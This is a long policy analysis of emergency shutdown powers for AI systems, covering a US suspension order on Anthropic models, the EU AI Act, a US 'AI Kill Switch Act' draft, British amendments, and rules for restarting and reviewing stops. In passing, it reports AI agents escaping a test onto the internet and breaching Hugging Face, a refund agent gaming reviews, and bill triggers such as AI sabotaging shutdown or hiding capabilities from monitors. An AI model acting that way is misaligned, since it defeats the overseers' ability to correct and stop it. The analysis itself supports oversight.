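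Airborne planes had to be allowed to land, because an aircraft's safe state is on the ground. Software can usually be stopped with less care, though an hour's notice would have helped customers save long jobs in progress. The permits for empty flights solved the kind of problem that the June order created, since, as Rozenshtein points out, a ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw.

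The FAA's order was a latched stop. By the time the agency lifted it on 18 November 2020, it had published the requirements for each aircraft. The flight-control software that had pushed the planes' noses down relied on a single sensor, and the new version compared two. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, fly each aircraft without passengers and retrain their pilots. An outsider could check whether a plane met these conditions, but not whether a promise to "coordinate" on future models had been kept.

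The FAA could publish its reasons for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX more easily because two crashes had already produced the evidence, and describing it did not help anyone cause a third. But insisting on evidence also delayed the FAA's decision. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier, while the FAA was still saying that it had no basis for doing so. If another plane had crashed on 12 March 2019, few people would have approved of the FAA's decision to wait.

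### Speed, reasons and the people cut off

Officials who put speed and secrecy first can cite the poultry case. A company that profits from a product will usually contest the danger, and the product stays in use while the two sides argue. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed White House official says "our hands were tied". thezvi, though scathing about the evidence, agrees that the White House needs the power to demand a takedown and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. That would have cost the company a few hours or days of sales and might have avoided the order.

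Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Flexible powers let officials respond to dangers that existing rules don't cover, but they also leave companies unsure what will trigger a stop and make suspicions about motives hard to dispel. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as a vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, while a White House official said that the two disputes were unrelated. Publishing the reasons for the order would have helped outsiders judge which account to believe.

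Critics who want notice and reasons come from different political camps. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the suspension order the kind of mandatory pre-approval that the President had ruled out in an executive order ten days earlier. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) calls for written notice, a chance to respond and repair the fault, fixed timelines and an appeal. It warns that companies will report fewer weaknesses if reporting one leads to a recall. The risk is serious because the government relied on Amazon's researchers to find the problem.

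The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* makes the most detailed proposal. Officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and would have to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would assess the danger, and the export-control bureau would act only on CAISI's finding.

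The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which ended after 18 days. It would have weakened the government's bargaining position, since Anthropic could have waited for the order to lapse. The requirement of "ongoing harm" seems too strict. It would have blocked the June order, because nobody had shown that anyone had used Fable 5 in an attack, but it would also block a suspension the day before a real attack. A finding of serious and imminent danger would be a better test.

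The people who used the models had no part in any of these talks. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform. According to TechSpot, Legion said that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Cyber-defence teams lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using to find weaknesses before attackers did. The British prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption for British users and did not get one.

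Users have a weak claim to a hearing under current law. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew its approval from a nursing home, forcing many elderly residents to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A software customer, who has less at stake than someone losing their home, is unlikely to succeed. Legion could reply that Lutnick aimed his order at users, since it applied based on their nationality, but the users he named did not include US companies.

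Officials could not hear from millions of users before an emergency stop, but they could consider users' losses when deciding how much to stop, and could invite written comments once the models were offline. A hospital or power company that depends on a model may know of a danger in stopping it that neither the developer nor the government has considered.

### Could an AI system be owed a review?

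Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that the law could require an off switch even for a future AI system that qualified as a legal person with a right to continue existing. Suspending a system while storing its weights and current state is reversible, so they compare it to quarantine or detention before trial, which governments may impose for public safety subject to regular review. A suspended system would likewise be owed periodic review of whether it was still dangerous. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon do not claim such rights for current models, which they say fail the leading tests of personhood, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would pass. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worry that granting rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. A right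 to review could cause delay if a court had to hear the case before the stop, but that risk is much smaller if the review comes afterwards, as it did for the racehorse trainer.

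## Emergency shutdown powers in laws and bills

Lutnick used export-control law in June because the United States has no statute on stopping AI systems. The European Union and South Korea have passed such laws, and in 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed their own.

### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act's stopping requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to give the person overseeing the system a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The maker has to work out what that state is. A program that ranks applicants can simply stop because the ranking can wait, but one that controls a patient's insulin pump can't, since cutting off the insulin and continuing the last dose could both harm the patient.

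Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do the job. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. The deployer can therefore stop using the system on fairly weak evidence and without anyone else's agreement.

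Regulators have a slower power. Articles 79 to 82 adapt the EU's procedure for unsafe products:

1. A national authority with good reason to suspect a risk evaluates the system.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and must notify the European Commission and the other member states.
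4. They have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission decides within six months of the notice.

Article 80 sets out a similar procedure for systems that their makers wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with all the rules.

This suits a hiring tool that turns out to be biased, but it is far too slow for a runaway system. At £2,000 a minute, the refund agent would cost the shop about £60 million in 15 working days. An authority can set a shorter deadline but must still evaluate the system first.

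The EU procedure protects companies better than the June order protected Anthropic. Under general EU product rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to reply. In an emergency, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Most of this has yet to take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 79 to 82 have applied since 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk duties begin, authorities can use them mostly against practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Since the same date, the Commission has also been able to request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. It would probably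 use that power in a European version of the Fable 5 dispute.

Perez notes that South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, a category that includes AI. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. Purely financial harm, such as an agent draining bank accounts, would not meet this test.

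Under California's SB 1047, developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled. The bill did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which developers cannot stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

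### What the US bill would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Lieu's website has a draft dated ten days earlier. Its main thresholds, deadlines and penalties match those that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives for the bill as introduced.

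The draft uses the same $100 million figure as SB 1047, measured as the cost of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others as a hosted service or through a similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The bill would not have covered it until 2027 if the test applies to each model separately, though Anthropic would have qualified at once if the test applies to all of a company's large models together. The draft tells the secretary of homeland security to update both definitions every year, so the secretary could settle the point and could also widen the law without a vote in Congress.

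The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have 90 days from enactment to issue a rule requiring each company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

These controls act on accounts and the model service, only two of the seven places where an operator can stop an agent. A script that an agent had already started on a customer's computer would keep running. The draft does not mention sub-agents, stolen credentials or payments in progress. It requires voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but companies may have to build their switches three months before those standards are due, 180 days after enactment.

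In writing the rule, the secretary must consider graduated responses to a credible risk, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. The secretary must also consider moving any work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which is the closest the draft comes to defining a safe state, and whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the draft only requires the secretary to consider the graduated responses, the final rule could leave them out.

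### When the secretary could order a stop

The secretary could not issue an emergency order on the strength of a risk alone. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary must determine that a *covered incident* has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
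- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Read literally, the last of these is very broad. For example, IBM found a customer-service agent that was approving refunds to earn good reviews, which its operator never intended. That agent would count if it ran on a large enough model. The main protection against a drastic order in such a case is the requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

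The definition may miss both events that prompted the bill. Lieu and Moran cited the June suspension and the Hugging Face break-in, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. In June, officials worried about what people might do with a jailbroken model. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or caused $100 million in damage, so the secretary probably could not have issued an order.

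The Hugging Face case is closer. The draft excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the draft does not define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system leaves its test environment would remove most of the doubt.

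### From order to appeal

A company that receives an order must carry it out and confirm this to the secretary. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and *telemetry*, the automatic records of what the system did, and tell users how the order might affect them. The secretary must then verify the stop through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. Verification is sensible, given that OpenAI overlooked a running copy of its research model for six days.

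The company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but the stop stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, apparently without asking for reconsideration first. Applied to the order that Anthropic received in June, the timetable would have looked like this:

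| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Order arrives | | Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm |
| Company asks for reconsideration | 48 hours from the order | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 pm |
| Secretary answers, or silence becomes a refusal | Five days from the request | Friday 19 June |
| Company petitions the court | 60 days from the order | 11 August |

Anthropic would have had only a weekend to write its request, but it would have known the outcome within a week. It would also have had a clear way to appeal to a judge, which export-control law does not offer. The five-day rule prevents the secretary from blocking an appeal by never answering, but a refusal by silence leaves the judges with no explanation to examine.

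The draft also does not require the secretary to give the company reasons for the order. Congress must receive a report on the determination behind the order, but the draft sets no deadline for it. A company could therefore spend its 48 hours guessing at the reasons, much as Anthropic did. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom of information laws.

The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. An order would be a latched stop, but the draft names no one to reset it. The company could argue in court that the stop was no longer proportionate once the danger had passed, but the draft sets no deadline for the court to decide.

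The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Both require notice and a hearing. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so each day of violating the emergency provisions could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year earns about $110 million a day, so the same fine would take less than a fifth of its daily revenue. The secretary can also refer the matter to the attorney general, who may ask a court to enforce the order, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

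### The argument over the bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to halt a cyber intrusion as it happens. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. During the roughly two and a half days that the agents were inside the company's systems, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents, so officials would not have known whom to order to stop. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August.

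But a company could use the switch itself without waiting for an order. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to shut down all the relevant models, and a legal duty to maintain a working stop might have shortened that. The draft would do more if it required drills, because without them a switch might not be fully tested until an emergency.

Thierer also warns that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. Knight Capital's assessment of its own controls shows that this can happen, since it was mostly an inventory. A minimum standard still helps if some companies fall short of it, and in July 2026 one leading company in the industry could not stop its own agents promptly.

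On competition, he argues that the bill would burden only American developers because American law does not govern Chinese systems. Reason compares this to commercial drones, arguing that years of US approvals let China take the lead. The comparison is weak because the draft requires no approval before a company releases a model. Being able to switch off its own service should cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue. False stops would cost more, and customers might prefer a supplier that no US official can turn off.

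Thierer's most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power, especially over a technology people use to communicate. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of fears about free speech, according to Reason. That bill would at least have limited emergency measures to 30 days unless officials renewed them.

Congressman Ted Lieu argues that AI has begun to take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Moran, quoted in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on Lieu's website, says that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". The June order strengthens their point about process, because it showed that the government could already shut down a model, with fewer safeguards than the draft bill provides. However, the bill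 does not make its own procedure exclusive, so an official could still avoid its appeals by sending a letter under export-control law.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027; otherwise he would have to introduce it again. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which would give him more influence in the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill on AI oversight, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. Lieu opposes using federal rules to limit what states can require, and that dispute may take up much of the time Congress has for AI legislation.

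### The British amendments

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. The clause would give ministers "last-resort powers" and fills several of the gaps in the American draft. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records its full text.

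| | US draft | Sobel's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | An AI system, or some users' access to it | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related breach or failure of important computer systems poses a catastrophic risk |
| Report to legislators | No deadline | Within seven days, with reasons |
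| Emergency drills | Not required | Regular |
| Before restarting | No conditions | An incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence |
| End date | None | None |

If officials closed premises or switched off systems themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or order compensation. The poultry owner in Chicago could similarly sue the inspectors if they were wrong.

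Switching off a data centre could also interrupt hospital records and bank payments that run in the same building as the faulty AI system. Sobel's clause does not require ministers to try stopping only that system first.

The clause would also cover fewer cases than its supporters hoped. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed the clause, as saying that it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the power could be triggered only by an AI system already available to many people in the UK or to essential services. It would not cover a model still in training, which leaves much the same gap as the American exclusion for testing.

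Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the clause, but the Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords without it. In early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net", for use only as a last resort.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection holds for models that run abroad, as many of those used in Britain do, but it is a poor reason to do without a power to shut down machines in Britain. Ministers could more reasonably have objected to the damage that closing a data centre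 by mistake would cause.

Clement-Jones also joined Baroness Kidron in proposing "red lines". Their clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would require certain AI services to be shown incapable of evading shutdown, and would require the AI Security Institute to approve them before release. No known test can prove that a model will never resist shutdown, so a strict reading would keep every advanced model out of the country.

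The government preferred to give orders to AI companies' customers. Its amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers direct a provider of essential services to remove, disable or modify a supplier's products if they pose a risk to national security. For example, a minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent even if the agent's developer was abroad and refused to help, though the agent would keep working for other customers. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. Ministers must normally give reasons and consult both the customer and the supplier, but on national security grounds they can skip either step and order the parties to keep the direction secret.

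On 19 October the government added a further amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith complains that ministers introduced it so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. Inspections might have revealed the weaknesses at OpenAI before July, but they would not let a minister stop a model that was already causing harm.

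### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Binding duties to stop a system are still unusual, and Perez found them in only seven of the forty instruments surveyed. Perez also found that American states have mostly imposed duties to report, assess or disclose, without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system.

The count is rough because it gives a voluntary guideline the same weight as an EU regulation that binds 27 countries. It also leaves out general laws that can stop an AI system without mentioning AI, as export-control law did in June. The survey therefore measures how much lawmakers have written about stopping AI, and governments may have considerably more power to do so than the count reflects.

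Perez studied reported AI incidents, about 80% of which involved no stop. He fixed the coding rules before two language models applied them separately. Fixing the rules first prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories until they produce the expected result.

Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but not against gaps in the reports that both relied on. If a journalist described the harm but didn't mention that an engineer shut the system down an hour later, both models would record that nobody stopped it. The models may also judge cases in similar ways, because laboratories train them on much of the same text. Human coders with access to the companies' own records would be a better check.

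The database leaves out cases that someone stopped before they did any harm, and this could matter even more. If there were one such case for every incident in the database, the share without a stop would fall from 80% to 40%. The study is therefore better evidence of what was missing in the cases that went wrong than of how often people fail to act.

The American bill's duty to build and maintain a switch would help with AI agents, where the gap was mostly technical, but less with informational, economic and societal harms, where the gap was mostly legal or institutional. For example, if a benefits office's software wrongly accuses claimants of fraud, the office can usually turn it off, but the claimants cannot, and often no outside official can do so quickly. The bill would not apply to such software, because it costs far less than $100 million to develop.

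Perez would also give the authorities emergency power over the computing infrastructure that AI systems run on, as Sobel's clause attempted to do. He would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that justifies a stop. He wants essential services to keep fallbacks that do not depend on AI, in case the stop fails.

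## Time limits, reason codes and review after the system is stable

Neither the US draft bill nor the British clause specifies when a stop should end. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose rules for a smaller kind of dispute, in which an online platform blocks a customer's AI agent. They want emergency suspensions to be "time-bounded and supported by logged technical reasons". If the danger is disputed or repairable, they would also give the agent's provider notice, time to fix the fault, an appeal and a route to *recertification* (passing the safety checks again).

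Zhang and Xu are concerned about platforms that use safety as a pretext. A shopper might let an agent log in to her account on a retail site, compare prices and place orders. The agent may overload the site or confuse its fraud checks, but it may also skip the adverts that earn the site money. A retailer can then shut out a competitor by citing security when it is really protecting its adverts, and outsiders can't easily tell. Their example is the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. They think a messaging app such as WeChat has a stronger case for restricting agents, because an agent there would read messages from people who never agreed to it.

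Their remedy is certification, preferably by independent auditors under public oversight. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still suspend it for a documented breach. In all 14 versions of their economic model, the threat of exclusion reduced investment in agents. Certification did better than full control by either platforms or users in 13 of them. The model's numbers are illustrative, and the suspension rules are recommendations that fit the model, not results derived from it.

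Perez asks much the same of governments. An emergency order should state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is needed, and specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met.

### What should expire

A time limit can end someone's authority to keep a system stopped, or it can restart the system. On a stock exchange, one time limit does both. For an AI agent, the two functions should be separate.

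When the shop's circuit breaker pauses refunds for 30 minutes, that limit should be a manager's deadline for taking over the decision. If no manager does, refunds stay off and the alarm goes to someone more senior. Similarly, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, required a driver whose train set off a warning detonator to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

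This default would be unfair when one company stops another's system, because a platform could exclude a competitor by doing nothing. In that case the suspension should lapse, but the agent should still need a valid certificate to return. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the expiry date on the permission to run, and a renewed permission can last no longer than the evidence that supports it. Together, these limits prevent a platform from blocking a sound agent indefinitely without letting a faulty one return just because time has passed.

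### When to restart

A stopped system should restart when the expected harm of restarting now is below the cost of waiting. Let r be the probability that the danger remains, D the damage it would do before the next stop, and W the cost of staying stopped a little longer. Restart when

r × D < W.

In a market, r usually falls by itself. Suppose a halt costs investors £1 million a minute and a disorderly reopening would cost them £50 million. The chance of a disorderly reopening starts at 40% and halves every five minutes as buyers arrive. At the shop, suppose the refund agent has a 90% chance of being faulty, and a second failure would cost £13,000 before the circuit breaker tripped. Keeping refunds off costs £1,800 per half-hour, or £300 every five minutes.

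| Minutes since the stop | Market: expected harm of restarting | Refund agent: expected harm of restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20 million | £11,700 |
| 5 | £10 million | £11,700 |
| 10 | £5 million | £11,700 |
| 15 | £2.5 million | £11,700 |
| Cost of waiting five more minutes | £5 million | £300 |

The market should reopen by the fifteenth minute, even though nobody has repaired anything. The agent's figure, however, falls only when somebody repairs the fault or shows that there wasn't one, because time doesn't correct a faulty instruction.

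If a timer restarted the agent after every 30-minute pause and the refund count reset to zero each time, the agent would lose £13,000 in the six and a half minutes after each restart. Over eight hours, 13 restarts would lose £169,000, whereas leaving refunds off all night would cost £28,800. If the fault sent refunds to the wrong accounts, customers would be out of pocket as well.

The rule is somewhat cautious because it assumes waiting removes all the danger. In the market example, waiting from the tenth minute to the fifteenth costs £5 million but removes only £2.5 million of expected harm, so under a stricter calculation the market would reopen by the tenth minute.

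### Renewing a stop

The longer a stop lasts, the more senior the person who renews it should be, and the more that person should have to show. The shop could use these limits:

| Who decides | Longest stop | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker or any clerk | 30 minutes | A reason code |
| Duty manager | 4 hours | Evidence that the danger is real, or that staff can't yet rule it out |
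| Head of operations | 3 days | What engineers have found and what they still have to repair |
| A director from another department | 7 days at a time | Why the agent can't safely do even part of its job |

Renewals easily become automatic, as the SEC's 37 consecutive orders against one company's shares showed. An authority can also issue a new order instead of renewing the old one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the first ban. Any new order about the same danger should therefore require fresh reasons,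 just as a renewal should.

An unrepaired fault is a good reason to keep an agent off for a second day, even if no new danger has appeared. The person renewing the stop should have to say what staff have learned since the last decision and why they have not finished the repair.

They should also consider a partial stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests narrowing what an agent may do when ending its authority entirely would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on the notice and repair periods in advance, in their contract.

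### Restarting in stages

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) divides the return to service into shadow mode, a supervised trial, restoration after an audit, and a further validation. In shadow mode, the refund agent would propose refunds, and staff would decide on and pay them.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds without a mistake. As a statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate after n correct cases in a row is probably below 3/n, which is 3% here. If the shop then lets the agent pay up to five £50 refunds a minute, it should lose no more than about £7.50 a minute, or £225 in half an hour. That is well below the £1,800 cost of waiting, so the agent can go live at this reduced speed.

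The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the 100 in the trial, but those 100 may not include the kind that caused the trouble. Eide and Holt therefore require every confirmed failure to become a compulsory test before the system returns. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, without using evidence from that class to justify authority in others. For example, a hundred correct refunds do not show that the agent can safely change a customer's bank details.

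Proof that the danger has gone can come before a full explanation. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 because of two battery incidents. Perez notes that the agency let the planes fly again once airlines had modified the battery system, before the accident investigation had finished. The changes included a steel enclosure meant to contain a battery fire however it started.

Minor stops need much less review. In the company security system described in *Beyond Zero* (2026), users can end some restrictions by passing a challenge, but only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

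### Reason codes and the stop record

Like an exchange's halt code or a plant's first-out record, a reason code for an AI agent should capture what someone or something noticed when the stop began. Eight codes would probably be enough:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LIMIT | A measured quantity crossed a preset limit |
| SCOPE | The agent acted outside its permission |
| DATA | The agent exposed data, or opened data it had no right to see |
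| ACCESS | Someone may have stolen credentials or slipped the agent false instructions |
| CONTACT | The control system lost contact with the agent |
| ORDER | A user, regulator or court required the stop |
| UNKNOWN | Something looks dangerous, and nobody yet knows why |
| DRILL | Staff are testing the stop |

The first four codes cover most of the grounds on which Zhang and Xu would let a platform suspend an agent, such as abnormal load or unauthorised access to data. Without UNKNOWN, a clerk with a sound suspicion but no known cause would have to invent one. The reviewer can add the cause later, next to the original code. Eide and Holt similarly separate raw logs, which nobody may alter, from the current assessment of the system, which staff can revise.

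A reason code alone is easy to fake. The retailer could enter LIMIT against every competing agent, so it should have to attach evidence, such as a log showing 900 requests a minute when the published limit is 600. A reviewer can then check whether the retailer's own shopping assistant made 1,000 requests a minute that day and stayed online.

A stop record needs to show who stopped the system, when, how much of it they stopped, what evidence they acted on, when their authority expires and who will review the decision.

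*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording which copies or sub-agents may carry the same fault and whether they can restart before the review. It warns that this record shows where the harm stopped but doesn't prove that the fault won't return after a restart.

Another lists work already under way, such as payments waiting at the bank. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that likewise never assumes that a submitted request has been cancelled.

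The last records what is keeping the system stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept supplied with air. According to Perez, firefighters put out a fire on that locomotive and left it shut down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, an engineer who restarts a payment server at night could unknowingly restore a stopped agent's access.

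### When the reason becomes a routine click

Hospitals have long experience with emergency powers that people must justify afterwards. Many patient-record systems have *break-glass* access, which lets clinicians who declare an emergency open records they normally couldn't. Like an emergency stop, this access takes effect at once on one person's word and relies on a later check, although it bypasses a protection rather than adding one.

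Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports Norwegian figures, possibly from the same logs, showing that about 45% of users had authorised themselves in this way and had between them opened about half of 100,000 patient records.

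Frequent use of an override may mean that the ordinary rules are too strict rather than that people are abusing it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of doctors who dismissed safety warnings while prescribing. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A count of overrides is therefore hard to interpret until somebody examines a sample.

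People also bypass systems that are awkward to use. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, reports that nurses sometimes override the pharmacist's check for non-urgent doses. The causes include queues and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits. One suggested remedy is to require nurses to give the medical reason for each override, so that administrators can see why overrides happen.

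An operator of AI agents could watch for the same drift. If nine in ten stops have the same reason code, or reviewers often disagree with the code chosen, staff are probably picking whichever code is quickest to enter.

### Who reviews a stop, and how soon

The reviewer should not be the person who ordered the stop or anyone on the team that repairs the system. *R-BED* requires this separation where the consequences are serious, and doesn't count a fault as fixed until someone outside the repair team has verified it. A small shop could have its finance controller do the review. For a government order, the reviewer should come from outside the department that issued it.

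A first look within a day and a full review within a week seem reasonable. The best evidence for speed comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a 2018 trial at a large US medical centre. The centre's monitoring system detected 444 employees opening patient records without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email warning that night, and the other 225 received none. Of those warned, 4 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of the others. The trial covered only rule-breakers at one hospital, so it supports prompt feedback on misuse more than it supports reviews in general.

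Reviewing everything may be impossible. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, report that the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million record accesses in one week. Hospitals mostly checked such logs by hand, after a complaint or when the patient was famous. Fabbri and LeFevre's software looked for an ordinary explanation for each access, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), the software could explain over 94% of accesses. The remaining 6% would be about 240,000 accesses a week, enough to keep 100 people busy full-time at one minute each.

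Emergency stops should be far rarer than that. The shop could review every manual stop, every stop that needed renewal and a random tenth of the rest. If the backlog still grows, *R-BED* treats that as a reason to escalate, because a signal nobody reviews isn't really being monitored.

A review should ask five things:

1. Was the stop justified by what people knew at the time?
2. Did it stop everything it was meant to stop, and how long did that take?
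3. What harm did the stop itself cause, and to whom?
4. Would a smaller stop have been enough?
5. What must change before the system restarts, and what can wait?

The answers have to lead to action. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Investigators identified the lack of visible response as a cause of the panic. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, about 100 of roughly 500 passengers got themselves off a train in similar circumstances. Perez reports that investigators saw the failure to apply the earlier lessons as a possible underlying factor.

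*R-BED* tries to prevent this by requiring a team to change at least one part of its evaluation before closing a failure. Jarmak similarly notes that software may still run a change that a reviewer has rejected, unless the reviewer's decision controls a gate that can block it. For the refund agent, the payment credential should stay locked until the reviewer signs.

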